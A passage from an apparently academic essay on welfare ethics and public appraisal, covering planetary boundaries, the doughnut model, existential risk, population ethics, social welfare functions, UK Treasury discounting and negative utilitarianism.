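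Ecologists will not know the minimum exactly either. If it might be as high as 200 hectares, the safe minimum standard would leave only 50 hectares for developers, and the town would give up £15 million of the £30 million gain. The standard does not settle whether that is an unreasonable price for avoiding the risk, though it probably isn't for a town with no other source of water.

### Planetary boundaries

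In 2009 a group of scientists applied the same reasoning to the whole Earth. They named nine processes that keep the planet roughly as it has been during the Holocene, the mild period of about 11,700 years in which farming and cities developed. For each process they looked for one or two measurable quantities, called control variables, and a level beyond which the risk of leaving those conditions increases. The climate boundary, for example, is 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air, compared with 280 before industrialization.

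The latest annual assessment, Planetary Health Check (2026), finds that humanity has crossed seven of the nine:

| Status in 2026 | Processes |
|---|---|
| High risk | Climate change; loss of living nature; nitrogen and phosphorus pollution; synthetic chemicals and other new substances |
| Increasing risk | Land use; fresh water; ocean acidification |
| Within the boundary | Ozone layer; airborne particles |

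This grouping comes from *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026). According to *9 ‘boundaries’ keep Earth livable. We’ve breached 7 of them* (Thompson, 2026), all seven are at their worst recorded values, and carbon dioxide has reached 426 parts per million. The German broadcaster DW reports earlier counts of three in 2009, four in 2015 and six in 2023. Not all of that increase is new damage, because in 2009 nobody had yet quantified the boundaries for chemicals or airborne particles. Losses can sometimes be reversed. The ozone layer, for example, is healing because governments agreed to ban the chemicals that were destroying it (Globaïa, *Planetary Health Check 2026*, 2026).

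The word "boundary" can mislead, because for most of the nine planetary boundaries nobody has found a single point at which the whole planet changes state. Katherine Richardson, an Earth systems scientist, told Thompson's magazine that crossing one is like having high blood pressure, which raises the risk of a heart attack without making one certain. That is a sensible way to understand the boundaries, but it means that where scientists set each one depends partly on a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, which they cannot make by measurement alone.

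Some boundaries look more arbitrary than others. Fanning and Raworth set the boundary for hazardous chemicals at 5 per cent of all the chemicals that industry produced in 2000, or 60 million tonnes a year. Production is now 1,964 million tonnes, an overshoot of about 3,170 per cent. If they had chosen 10 per cent, the overshoot would be about 1,540 per cent. Production would exceed the boundary either way, but the size of the overshoot means little because it depends so much on the percentage chosen.

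A global total can also hide local problems such as water shortages, since rain in Norway does not help a farmer beside a dry river in Spain. This is not an issue for carbon dioxide, which mixes through the whole atmosphere wherever it is emitted. Using the Holocene as the baseline has another weakness. Ten thousand years of farming show that Holocene conditions are safe for people, but not that all other conditions are dangerous, or how much welfare would decline under them.

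These problems don't justify ignoring the boundaries, because governments that waited for scientists to locate a threshold exactly would probably have crossed it by then. The boundaries are most useful for climate and ozone, where the process is global and the science is strongest. The count of seven crossed boundaries is less useful because it gives chemicals the same weight as climate.

### The doughnut

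The economist Kate Raworth combined the planetary boundaries with minimum standards for people in a diagram of two rings, which she called the doughnut. The inner ring is a social foundation, covering needs such as food, health, housing and a political voice, and the outer ring is the nine boundaries. Humanity should live between the two, so that nobody lacks the essentials and the planet stays stable.

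Fanning and Raworth measure both rings with 35 indicators. They express ecological overshoot as a percentage of the distance between the pre-industrial level and the boundary. In 2021–2022 carbon dioxide was at 416 parts per million, 66 above a boundary that is itself 70 above the pre-industrial level, so the overshoot was 94 per cent. Their main results are:

| | 2000 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of people below the social minimum | 47% | 35% |
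| Median overshoot of ecological boundaries | 75% | 96% |

The world economy more than doubled over the same period. Progress would have to be about five times as fast to bring everyone up to the social minimum by 2030. The richest fifth of countries, with 15 per cent of the world's people, cause 44 per cent of the overshoot on the median indicator. The poorest two fifths, with 42 per cent of the people, have 63 per cent of the shortfall.

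The 35 per cent figure is the median of indicators that range from the 9 per cent of people without electricity to the 75 per cent who see widespread corruption, so it does not mean that one group of people lacks everything. Some indicators also classify everyone in a country together. For example, everyone counts as deprived if they live in a country where more than 25 in 1,000 children die before the age of five. If a country of 1.4 billion people reduced its rate from 26 to 24, more than a sixth of humanity would leave the deprived group at once, although few families would notice any difference.

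Fanning and Raworth infer that nations should stop depending on endless economic growth. Their figures alone do not establish this. They also show deprivation falling as countries get richer, and the ozone layer stopped deteriorating while the world economy grew. A supporter can answer that industry had cheap substitutes for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and that fertiliser and fossil fuels are much harder to replace. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the case depend on evidence about substitutes, which the doughnut does not contain. Fanning and Raworth also acknowledge that nothing in the diagram connects the rings, so it cannot show how much pressure on the planet it would take to lift everyone above the minimum.

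### Trust and institutions

Good lives depend on working courts and honest officials about as much as on clean water, but researchers are much worse at measuring the quality of these institutions. Dasgupta (2011) includes "institutional capital" among a country's assets in *Inclusive National Accounts*, but nobody has a convincing shadow price for it. Arrow and colleagues treat institutional changes as external to their model because there is no reliable theory of how politics and economies shape each other. A slow decline in judicial independence would therefore appear in their accounts only as part of r, the term that also includes inventions and everything else they do not explain.

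Three of the doughnut's indicators come close to measuring enabling conditions. The share of people who say they have nobody to count on in times of trouble was 21 per cent in 2005 and 24 per cent in 2021–2022, with no clear trend. The share who perceive widespread corruption fell from 80 to 75 per cent. The share living under autocratic regimes rose from 46 per cent in 2000–2001 to 71 per cent.

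Each of these measures can mislead. If a newspaper exposes a bribery ring, more people will perceive corruption, even though the exposure is a sign that the press is working. If prosecutors are too frightened to bring cases, perceived corruption may fall. The share of people living in autocracies moves in large jumps, since reclassifying one country the size of India changes it by about 18 percentage points. Average trust can stay level while one ethnic group loses all confidence in the police and another gains some.

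Researchers can learn more by watching what institutions do. They can record whether courts ever rule against the government, whether leaders who lose elections leave office, how long poor litigants wait for a hearing, and how often strangers return a lost wallet. No formula would convert these observations into pounds, and a false price would be worse than none because it would let a planner treat a new motorway as compensation for a court's loss of independence. Minimum standards are more suitable, such as a rule that a government may not postpone elections indefinitely, whatever the economic benefits. Such a rule needs no precise measurement, but someone has to be willing to enforce it against the people in power.

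### Humanity itself

Hans Jonas's imperative not to compromise the conditions for humanity's indefinite continuation sets a minimum of this kind for the whole species. On his view, people may risk their own lives, but never the life of humanity. Jonas thought a new principle was necessary because he saw no logical contradiction in willing that the present generation live splendidly and that humanity then end. Kant's rule that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow would therefore not forbid it.

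Later philosophers developed the idea as existential risk. Nick Bostrom defines this as the risk of human extinction or of anything else that would permanently and drastically destroy humanity's potential, such as a worldwide tyranny that could never fall. The second part matters because, under the axiom, people should preserve the conditions of *good* lives, and humanity could survive with very bad ones.

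Derek Parfit explained what is special about extinction by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everybody. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, since survivors of the first could rebuild civilisation and have descendants for a very long time. His conclusion depends on counting people who might never exist. Someone who counts only the living would see the second war as about 1 per cent worse.

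The wealth approach is of little use for assessing extinction, because shadow prices measure small changes. Researchers can work with probabilities instead. If the chance of extinction were 0.1 per cent every year, humanity would last another 1,000 years on average, and halving the chance would double that to 2,000. But nobody knows the true probability, and it is unlikely to stay constant.

Humanity's long survival limits how high the risk of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and giant volcanoes, could be. Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If that risk had been 1 in 10,000 every year, their chance of lasting so long would have been about two in a billion, so the natural risk is almost certainly lower. The argument is weaker than it looks, because only a species that survived could make it. Nuclear weapons and engineered diseases are too recent for this method,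 so analysts have to rely on near misses, expert judgement and signs of exposure, such as the number of warheads ready to launch.

Small probabilities can matter even without a good estimate of them. If an experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people now alive, the expected number of deaths is 8,000, not counting future generations. A regulator who would not allow a factory to kill 8,000 people has some reason to stop the experiment too.

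Jonas would forbid it without calculating the risks and benefits. Taken literally, his rule is too strict, because almost any new technology carries some remote chance of disaster, and so does refusing to develop it. A rocket that could deflect an asteroid could also carry a warhead. Someone who wants humanity to continue therefore has to compare the risk of building the rocket with the risk of not having it when an asteroid comes.

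## Deciding who counts and adding up across people and generations

Weighing the risk of building an asteroid-deflecting rocket against the risk of not having one requires comparing effects on people alive today with effects on people who may never be born. The result depends on which of these people count and how gains to some combine with losses to others.

### Residents, foreigners and animals

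For British officials, HM Treasury defines the social value of a proposal as its value to UK residents. Counting only residents can change whether a proposal appears to do more good than harm. Suppose a country builds a dam that, for one year, raises the life satisfaction of 10,000 residents by 0.2 points and lowers that of 30,000 people across the border by 0.1. The dam produces a net gain of 2,000 WELLBYs if only residents count, but a net loss of 1,000 if everyone counts equally. It does more good than harm only if a point for a foreigner is worth less than two thirds of a point for a resident.

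The usual defence of favouring citizens is that a government works for the people who elect and fund it, much as parents feed their own children first. That is a fair reason to spend most of a budget at home, but a poor reason to ignore harm done to outsiders, since parents may not steal a neighbour's food to feed their children. A reasonable compromise is to let governments give their own citizens some priority when choosing whom to help, while counting harm to people abroad in full.

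If pain is bad for a person because of how it feels, the same pain is bad for a hen for the same reason, but a hen may not be able to feel as much. Researchers call the distance between the best and worst an animal can feel at one time its welfare range. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities estimated welfare ranges from dozens of traits, such as play and anxiety-like behaviour, assuming that hedonism is true. With the human range set at 1, its median estimates were about 0.52 for pigs, 0.33 for chickens and 0.03 for shrimp. Plausible values for chickens ran from 0.002 to 0.87. Counting neurons instead would give a chicken about 1/400 of the human range, but nobody has shown that feeling grows in proportion to neurons.

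If pain scales with the welfare range, sparing 1,000 hens an hour of their worst pain is like sparing 330 people an hour of theirs, on the median estimate. The high estimate is 870 people and the low estimate is two. These figures are too uncertain to settle a close choice between people and hens, but they are good enough to use when a cheap change would spare millions of birds pain.

Someone could accept that a hen feels a third as much as a person and then halve that weight because she is only a hen. This second discount needs its own defence. The usual defence, that she lacks reason and language, would also reduce the weight of a newborn baby. Appealing to the special bond between humans works no better than appealing to nationality. Such a bond may justify helping humans first, but it does not make an animal's pain any milder.

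### Future people and possible people

A rusting drum of chemicals that blinds a child in 2126 harms her as much as it would harm a child today. But decisions made now also affect who will be alive in 2126. If salt water ruins the town's aquifer, different workers will move there, meet different partners and have different children. Suppose the residents of 2126 are then at 5 on the satisfaction scale, while the people who would have lived there if the wells had been sealed would have been at 7. None of the actual residents can complain that sealing the wells would have made them better off, because they would never have been born.

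Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Anyone who thinks an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody has to say that ruining the aquifer did no harm to the people of 2126. Most people find this very hard to believe. The simplest solution is to compare how well off people will be, whoever they turn out to be.

This is enough when the number of people is the same either way. When it is not, someone has to decide whether an extra life makes the world better. On the total view, a new life adds its welfare minus the neutral level, which is the point on the scale where a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. For a life at 4, everything depends on where that point is:

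| Neutral level | Value of a life at 4, per year | Over 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4 | +320 |
| 2 | +2 | +160 |
| 5 | −1 | −80 |

The case for setting the neutral level at 0 is that nearly everyone on the scale wants to go on living. But people who already exist have children, friends and unfinished plans, so their wish to continue is weak evidence that it is good to create a life like theirs. The case for 5 is that it is the middle of the scale, where satisfaction and dissatisfaction might balance. But saving the life of someone at 4 would then count as a loss. The evidence for 2 is the small survey that the Treasury set aside when it priced the WELLBY. Using 1 instead lowered the price by only about a seventh, but in questions about population the choice of neutral level can determine whether a change counts as a benefit or a harm.

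A low neutral level leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. If the neutral level is 2, ten billion people at 8 are worth 10 × 6 = 60 billion points a year. A population of 601 billion at 2.1, whose lives are barely worth living, is worth 601 × 0.1 = 60.1 billion and therefore ranks higher.

Critical-level theories avoid this by keeping the neutral level at 2 for people who already exist, but requiring a new life to reach a higher level, say 5, before it improves the world. Adding a hundred people at 4, who are glad to be alive, then counts as −100 a year, while adding ten people at 0, whose lives are bad for them, counts as −50. The theory therefore ranks adding the hundred as worse than adding the ten. Judging by average welfare has even worse implications. If everyone is at 1, adding someone at 1.5 raises the average, although her life is also bad for her.

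Many people would rather say that creating a happy person is neither good nor bad, but taken literally, this is inconsistent. Suppose a couple could have no child, have a daughter with a wellbeing level of 6, or have the same daughter with a level of 8. If having her at either level is exactly as good as having no child, then having her at 6 is as good as having her at 8. But 8 is better for her and worse for nobody. Defenders can reply that the childless outcome is incomparable with the other two, rather than equally good. This is consistent, but it leaves them unable to rank the outcomes in the cases where they most need a ranking.

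No theory of population avoids every unwelcome result, but people can make practical decisions without one. Most policies hardly change how many people will ever live. When a policy does, analysts can report the result at several neutral levels. Suppose humanity can expect another 100 billion lives at a wellbeing of 4 out of 10. The experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would prevent an expected 100,000 future lives, on top of the 8,000 expected deaths among the living. Preventing those lives is a further loss if the neutral level is 2, a gain if it is 5, and irrelevant to anyone who counts only existing people. If a formula counts extinction as a gain because people average 4, that is a better reason to doubt the formula than to run the experiment.

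### The sum, priority and the worst off

A social welfare function turns the welfare levels of many individuals into one ranking of outcomes. Three are especially common. The utilitarian sum adds everyone's welfare:

W = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Prioritarianism, which gives priority to the worse off, first passes each person's welfare through a function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root:

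W = √w₁ + √w₂ + … + √wₙ

Leximin compares the worst-off person in each outcome. If they are equally badly off it compares the next worst off, and so on.

Suppose a council can afford either a sports programme that would raise Omar from 8 to 9.3 or a visiting scheme that would raise Jean from 4 to 5.

| Rule | Helping Omar | Helping Jean | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | +1.3 | +1.0 | Omar |
| Square root | √9.3 − √8 = 0.221 | √5 − √4 = 0.236 | Jean |
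| Leximin | Lowest level stays at 4 | Lowest level rises to 5 | Jean |

Under the square root, Omar would have to gain about 1.39 points to tie with Jean, while under leximin no gain to Omar would be enough.

A utilitarian will object that Omar's benefit really is larger, because the numbers measure welfare and so already reflect that money or company does less for someone who has plenty of it. Prioritarians accept this and answer that a person's claim to help depends on how badly off she is as well as on how much she would gain. Many people share that view, but it does not settle how much priority the worse off should get.

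The results of using the square root also depend on where the scale starts. If the neutral level is 2 and the function applies to welfare above that level, Omar starts at 6 and Jean at 2, and Omar would need about 1.66 points to tie. Below the neutral level, the square root is undefined among real numbers, so including lives worse than nothing requires a different function.

Leximin is too extreme for most public decisions. If one person is at 2.0 and a million others are at 2.1, it requires raising the one person to 2.01 rather than raising the million to 5.1. Its supporters can say that nobody should be left at the bottom for the sake of other people's comfort, but in this case the million are nearly at the bottom too.

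### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi offered a mathematical argument for adding. It uses expected utility, which is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added together. The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. Every individual ranks risky prospects consistently enough to act as if maximising expected utility.
2. The ranking for society is consistent in the same way.
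3. If everybody is indifferent between two prospects, they are equally good for society. If somebody prefers one and nobody prefers the other, the preferred one is better.

It follows that the social ranking must be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

Each weight *a* is positive. Equal weights require a further premise of impartiality and a way to compare utility between people. Such comparisons are as difficult here as they are for survey answers.

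An example shows why the assumptions are a problem for prioritarians. Ann and Ben can each have a welfare of 4.5 for certain, or toss a coin that will put one of them at 9 and the other at 1. If both care only about their expected welfare, both prefer the coin, which gives each an expected 5. The square-root rule favours the certain option, because its total is 2 × √4.5 ≈ 4.24, while the coin's total is √9 + √1 = 4 whichever way it lands. Following the rule therefore means denying Ann and Ben a gamble that both prefer and that affects nobody else. A prioritarian can reply that one of them will end up at 1, and that having had good odds will not make that person's life any better.

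The main objection to the theorem, which Amartya Sen raised and John Weymark developed, is that its "utilities" may not be amounts of welfare. They are numbers that represent how people choose between gambles. Suppose Ann and Ben are cautious, so that their utility is the square root of their welfare. The coin toss now gives each of them an expected utility of (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2, against 2.12 for the certain option, so both refuse the toss. Adding up these utilities means adding the square roots of welfare, which is what the prioritarian wanted. The theorem therefore supports adding up utilities, but does not show that we should add up welfare.

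Defenders of adding up utilities can define welfare as whatever people trade off at a constant rate when they face risk. The sum of utilities is then a sum of welfare by definition, but a life satisfaction survey may measure something else.

Peter Diamond attacked the second assumption instead. If Ann and Ben need the same kidney equally badly, giving it to Ann produces the same total as tossing a coin. Most people think the coin is fairer. A utilitarian can count the unfairness as a harm to Ben, though this seems to miss the point if Ben never finds out how the hospital chose.

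### Weighting income

Utilitarians and prioritarians agree that an extra pound usually does more good in a poor household than in a rich one. British appraisal guidance allows for this by multiplying gains and losses of money by a weight:

weight = (national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3

A group on half the median income gets a weight of 2^1.3, or about 2.5, and a group on twice the median gets about 0.4. The exponent is the elasticity of the marginal utility of consumption, which measures how quickly the value of an extra pound falls as people get richer. Doubling someone's income halves the value of an extra pound to them if the exponent is 1, and cuts it by about 59 per cent if the exponent is 1.3.

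Small differences in the exponent can change whether a scheme passes. Suppose a scheme gives £1,000 to a household on half the median income and costs households on the median £2,400. With an exponent of 1.3, the benefit is worth £2,462 and the scheme passes. The scheme fails with an exponent of 1.25, when the benefit is worth £2,378, and with an exponent of 1, when it is worth £2,000.

The *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report commissioned by the Treasury, found that government departments use these weights inconsistently and recommended applying them routinely. It also recommended an exponent of 1.25, which it describes as giving 2.4 times the weight to the wellbeing of someone with half another person's income. Strictly, the weight applies to that person's money rather than their wellbeing. An analyst who has already converted a benefit into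 WELLBYs, counting everyone's points equally, should not also apply an income weight unless she wants to give the poor extra priority and says so.

### Discounting later years

Future generations will probably be richer than this one, so the same reasoning gives an extra pound less weight when it arrives later. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the guidance from February of that year, combined this effect with two others:

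discount rate = pure time preference + catastrophic risk + (elasticity × growth)

3.5% = 0.5% + 1.0% + (1.0 × 2.0%)

Pure time preference is the preference for having a benefit now just because it is now. Catastrophic risk covers disasters and other disruptions that appraisals normally leave out. It also includes a small allowance for the fact that a project's benefits tend to rise and fall with the economy. It is not an estimate of the chance of extinction; if it were, humanity would have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century. The last term, the wealth effect, reflects how much richer people are likely to be in the future.

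The rate fell to 3 per cent from year 31 and 2.5 per cent from year 76, because nobody knows what growth will be that far ahead. To value a benefit in year 50, an official therefore discounted it for 20 years at 3 per cent and 30 years at 3.5 per cent:

1 ÷ (1.035³⁰ × 1.03²⁰) = 0.197

The guidance also had a lower set of discount rates for health. It had another set, without pure time preference, that officials used as a check on projects lasting more than 50 years.

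| | Years 1–30 | Years 31–50 | Value today of 1 unit in year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.5% | 3.0% | 0.1973 |
| Without pure time preference | 3.0% | 2.57% | 0.2479 |
| Health | 1.5% | 1.286% | 0.4955 |

Removing impatience raises the value of the distant benefit by about a quarter, and treating it as health makes it two and a half times as large. The discount rate for health is lower because an extra year of life does not become less valuable to people as they get richer, so the wealth effect drops out. People also cannot save or lend health as they can money. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, Hayden Holmes adds that many people would accept slightly worse health now for better health when they are old, which is the opposite of impatience.

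On a utilitarian view, the income weights and the discount rate depend on the same quantity, but they used different values for it. An exponent of 1.3 makes an extra pound worth 2.46 times as much to a person as to a neighbour with twice the income, while an elasticity of 1.0 makes a pound to this generation worth only twice as much as a pound to a next generation with twice the income. A prioritarian could defend using more than 1.0 for the neighbours, because she cares about the poor for a further reason, but she would then have to extend the same concern to a poorer generation. Using 1.3 in both places would have raised the discount rate to 4.1 per cent and given future people even less weight.

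Pure time preference is the hardest part to defend. At 0.5 per cent a year, it makes someone's suffering in 139 years count half as much as the same suffering today. Frank Ramsey, whose 1928 work is the source of the formula, thought such discounting ethically indefensible. The best argument for it is that a rate of zero can require too much sacrifice from the living. In a town of 10,000 people, a gain of 0.01 points each, lasting 10,000 years, comes to a million WELLBYs. That would outweigh taking 7 points from each of the present residents for 14 years. But this is an objection to unlimited sacrifice, and it would be more honest to meet it by limiting what a generation has to give up than by treating later pain as if it hurt less.

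### What the 2026 review changed

The Treasury commissioned the review partly because it worried that a rate of 3.5 per cent undervalued large investments whose benefits take decades to arrive, as HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026) explains. Freeman and Groom found that the growth figure of 2 per cent was out of date, since it reflected the years from 1949 to 1999. They cut it to 1.5 per cent, raised the elasticity to 1.25 so that it would match the income weights, and subtracted 0.5 points for the possibility of rare economic disasters:

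0.5% + (1.25 × 1.5%) − 0.5% = 1.875%

They rounded this up to 2 per cent after comparing it with the yields on inflation-protected government bonds, a survey and other countries' guidelines. They then added 1 percentage point because most projects pay off best when the economy is doing well and people need the benefits least. The resulting rate is 3 per cent for the first 30 years and 2.5 per cent for the next 45, so a unit in year 50 would be worth 0.251 today, up from 0.197.

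The government adopted the 3 per cent headline rate in its October Budget and promised to review the rate every five years. The University of York (2026), where Freeman works, reports that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part. Analysts should take the income exponent and the treatment of health from the guidance the Treasury updated on 28 October, which may not follow the review on either point.

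Freeman and Groom recommended abolishing the separate discount rate for health. Officials would convert each year's health effects into money, let the value of health grow as people get richer, and discount it like everything else. At the old rate of 3.5 per cent, letting the value grow by 2 per cent a year gives almost the same result as discounting health at 1.5 per cent. At 3 per cent, the same growth would leave a net rate of about 1 per cent, so a year of health in year 30 would count for 0.75 of a year today instead of 0.64. Growth of 1.5 per cent would bring it back to 0.64. The debate would therefore shift to how fast the value of health grows, which Freeman and Groom want the Treasury to estimate properly.

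They also recommended dropping the check that leaves out pure time preference, and publishing undiscounted costs and benefits for each period so that people can discuss fairness between generations separately. These figures are more informative than the check because they show who bears the costs and when. But a minister who sees only these figures and one discounted total will not know how much of that total depends on pure time preference. The check takes a few minutes with a spreadsheet, so there is little reason to drop it.

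Freeman and Groom's most useful proposal for preserving enabling conditions is to use lower discount rates for projects that bring benefits mainly in a disaster, such as preparations for a pandemic. The ordinary rate is based on the assumption that people will be richer when the benefits arrive. If consumption instead fell by 1 per cent a year, the old formula would give 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5 per cent. Using 3.5 per cent to judge a project that might prevent such a fall therefore means assuming that the disaster will not happen. Freeman and Groom would discount such projects at 1.5 per cent for 30 years and 1 per cent for the next 45, with the Treasury's consent. A unit in year 50 would then be worth 0.524, more than twice as much as under their standard rates.

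A discount rate alone cannot account for an extinct species or a ruined aquifer. Freeman and Groom recommend separate shadow prices for losses that nothing can replace. For irreversible losses, they recommend methods that put a value on keeping a choice open. Suppose the town can wait five years for a better survey of its aquifer before deciding whether to drill near it. Drilling now would bring in income sooner, but the town would lose the chance to act on what the survey finds.

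## Deciding what gives way when the three requirements conflict

If a town waits five years for a better survey before drilling, it protects the aquifer but loses five years of drilling income, which could have paid for music lessons or pain relief. Even after the town has settled whose welfare counts and how to add it up, it has to decide how far one requirement may give way to another.

One way to resolve a conflict is to weight each requirement and choose the option with the highest weighted sum. Some people keep the sum but give suffering extra weight, for example by counting each point of it twice. Under lexical priority, one aim decides first and the others only break ties, much as the second letter of a word affects dictionary order only when the first letters match. A floor rule excludes any option that falls below set minimum levels, whatever its gains elsewhere, and maximises among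 the rest.

The town's riverside path was worth 1,000 points of life satisfaction, its pain clinic 600 and sealing its old wells 200. Suppose the town has also set a rule that the yearly chance of losing its aquifer must stay below 1 per cent, and suppose only sealing the wells would achieve this.

| Rule | Choice | Choice if the clinic could treat only one patient |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | Path (1,000 to 600) | Path (1,000 to 3) |
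| Suffering counts double | Clinic (1,200 to 1,000) | Path (1,000 to 6) |
| Lexical priority for suffering | Clinic | Clinic |
| Floors, then the sum | Wells | Wells |

### Sums, with and without extra weight for suffering

The best thing about a weighted sum is that it includes every gain and loss, no matter whose. The weights are also explicit, so anyone who disagrees with them can argue for others. People accept such trade-offs all the time, as when parents drive their children to the beach despite a small risk of a crash.

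The trouble is that enough small pleasures can outweigh any agony. Suppose a television stunt would put one man through an hour of agony, which counts as a loss of 100,000 points, and give two million viewers 0.1 points each. The stunt would produce a net gain of 100,000 points. Giving suffering ten times as much weight would rule it out, but only until the audience passed ten million.

Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a joyful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one imprisoned child, seems to show that many people reject such trade-offs altogether. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, doubts this. He thinks readers sympathise with the citizens who walk away because the city is using the child. When he imagines that the child suffers in a distant country for unrelated reasons, and that rescuing her would destroy the city's happiness, he no longer feels that the happiness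 must be given up. Jamie Mayerfeld considered a similar case and still felt that it must. A ban on using people in this way would stop the stunt without changing any weights, but it would not satisfy Mayerfeld.

Giving suffering extra weight can also overrule people's choices about their own lives. Suppose each of 1,000 marathon runners expects 10 points of pain and 15 points of satisfaction. If suffering counts double, the race counts as a net loss of 5,000 points, although every runner gains and nobody else is affected. The obvious fix is to apply the extra weight only when one person would suffer so that another could be happier.

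Giving suffering extra weight also risks counting its intensity twice. Evolution may have made animals' worst pains more intense than their best pleasures, since an animal loses more from a fatal injury than it can gain from one good meal. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* responds to critics who regard this asymmetry as an accident of biology and expect the best possible pleasure to be as intense as the worst possible pain. Whoever is right, the intensity of actual pain belongs in the measurement of suffering. Someone who has already counted an hour of extreme pain as 50 hours of mild pain needs a separate moral reason to multiply it again.

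### Popper's asymmetry and the world-destroyer

Popper's remark that only suffering makes a direct appeal for help is such a reason. He also denied that pain is negative pleasure on one continuous scale, and held that pleasure cannot outweigh pain, "especially not one man's pain by another man's pleasure". Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* quotes further passages in which he calls the fight against suffering a duty and leaves the promotion of happiness mainly to private initiative. He did not think he could prove any of this, and *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism* quotes him as saying that the point is "not one for rational argument".

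The philosopher Toby Ord, whose essay the critique answers, divides negative utilitarianism into four versions. On the absolute version, only suffering matters. On the lexical version, happiness matters too, but only as a tie-breaker. On the lexical threshold version, no amount of happiness can outweigh certain suffering, such as torture, but happiness can outweigh milder suffering. The weak version gives suffering more weight than happiness.

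The most famous objection to the absolute version comes from R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), which imagines a ruler with a weapon that could instantly and painlessly destroy the human race. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying, so the absolute version would oblige the ruler to use it. Smart added that, on this view, even a painful murder could be a kindness, because the toothache and illness ahead of a man usually outweigh the brief pain of a dagger in his back. But he granted Popper that people agree more readily on evils than on goods, which is a good reason for a government to concentrate on evils.

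Popper set two other principles alongside reducing suffering, to tolerate the tolerant and to resist tyranny. A ruler who kills everyone violates both. Smart replied that tyranny is bad because it leads to misery in the long run, and that there would be no long run after the explosion. His brother, J. J. C. Smart, thought in *Negative utilitarianism* that a charitable reader should not take Popper to be a negative utilitarian in this sense. That seems right about Popper, but it leaves negative utilitarianism itself undefended.

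Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, defends it by comparison. He argues that traditional utilitarianism, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight, has implications at least as bad. Suppose someone could kill everyone and replace them with new beings, with these invented totals:

| | Happiness | Suffering | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everyone alive | 50 | 10 | +40 |
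| Kill everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kill and replace everyone | 80 | 30 | +50 |

A traditional utilitarian must kill and replace everyone. A negative utilitarian must not do this, because replacing them would triple the suffering, but must kill everyone without replacing them if that option is available. Knutsson concludes that the objection gives no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism to the negative kind. His argument succeeds against utilitarians who use Smart's objection, but not against people who reject both theories because they believe killing violates rights.

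Other defenders point out that a view about what is bad does not by itself determine what anyone may do. Ajantaival (2023), in *Varieties of minimalist moral views*, notes that someone can care only about reducing bad things and still accept duties not to kill, or admire a character that would never consider killing. Even people who judge acts purely by their results have reason to protect lives as a general rule, because a society that tolerated killing in the name of compassion would become frightened, violent and worse at solving its problems. This is a good account of how suffering-focused people should behave, but it doesn't answer Smart's imaginary case, in which the weapon works perfectly and nobody is left to be frightened. That case shows that reducing suffering can't be the only principle, and it is only one of the axiom's three requirements.

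Ord also has a gentler objection that involves no killing. In a world of love and joy, somebody pricks a thumb on a rose thorn. A lexical negative utilitarian would have to reduce everyone to a dull life of muzak and potatoes if that would prevent the prick. The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that the story is persuasive in large part because it describes a loss. If nobody existed yet, it argues, creating perfectly untroubled people instead of joyful people with one thorn would wrong nobody. The reframing helps, since readers do tend to imagine the dull people as bored or bereaved. But most parents choosing between these two lives for a future child would surely accept the thorn.

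### Views on which nothing offsets suffering

Those parents assume that joy has value of its own, which could make up for the thorn. Ajantaival (2023), in *Minimalist views of wellbeing*, asks what justifies this assumption. On the minimalist views he describes, there are no independent goods to put on the other side of the scale, and a life goes better only by containing less of what is bad. The views differ about what that is:

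- Tranquilism, which Lukas Gloor proposed, locates the bad in craving, a felt need for one's present experience to change. A moment without craving is as good as a moment can be, whether it is blissful, calm or spent in dreamless sleep.
- Christoph Fehige's antifrustrationism counts frustrated preferences as bad but sees no gain in creating a new preference and then satisfying it. This agrees with most people's reaction to Parfit's drug, which gave its users a fresh desire every morning.
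- Minimalist list theories turn the usual goods around, so that ignorance and lack of freedom make a life worse, while knowledge and freedom only bring it up to an untroubled level.

Ajantaival's strongest example against offsetting is a life that alternates between unbearable agony and great delights. If the delights are large enough, a theory that subtracts bad from good must rank this life above an untroubled one, yet many people would not choose the alternating life. He also reports that many people who examine their own experience find no pleasure that is the exact opposite of suffering. They find that much of what they took for a positive good is relief from boredom, hunger or tension.

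That is true of only some pleasures. A man who stops on his way home to listen to a blackbird need not have been uneasy before it sang. People may also refuse to accept agony in exchange for delight, but they readily put up with blisters for a mountain view. This suggests that they think pleasure can outweigh mild suffering, but not the worst suffering.

Accepting a minimalist view would also remove most of the axiom's first requirement, to promote flourishing. On such a view, cello lessons would do a contented ten-year-old no good in themselves, though they might spare her some loneliness later. Minimalists value such things highly as means, and the Center for Reducing Suffering expects that, in practice, large sacrifices would be worth making on these views for lasting resources that prevent suffering. Promoting flourishing would then be only a way of reducing suffering, which is not what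 most people who accept the axiom mean by it.

### Small steps from agony to a pinprick

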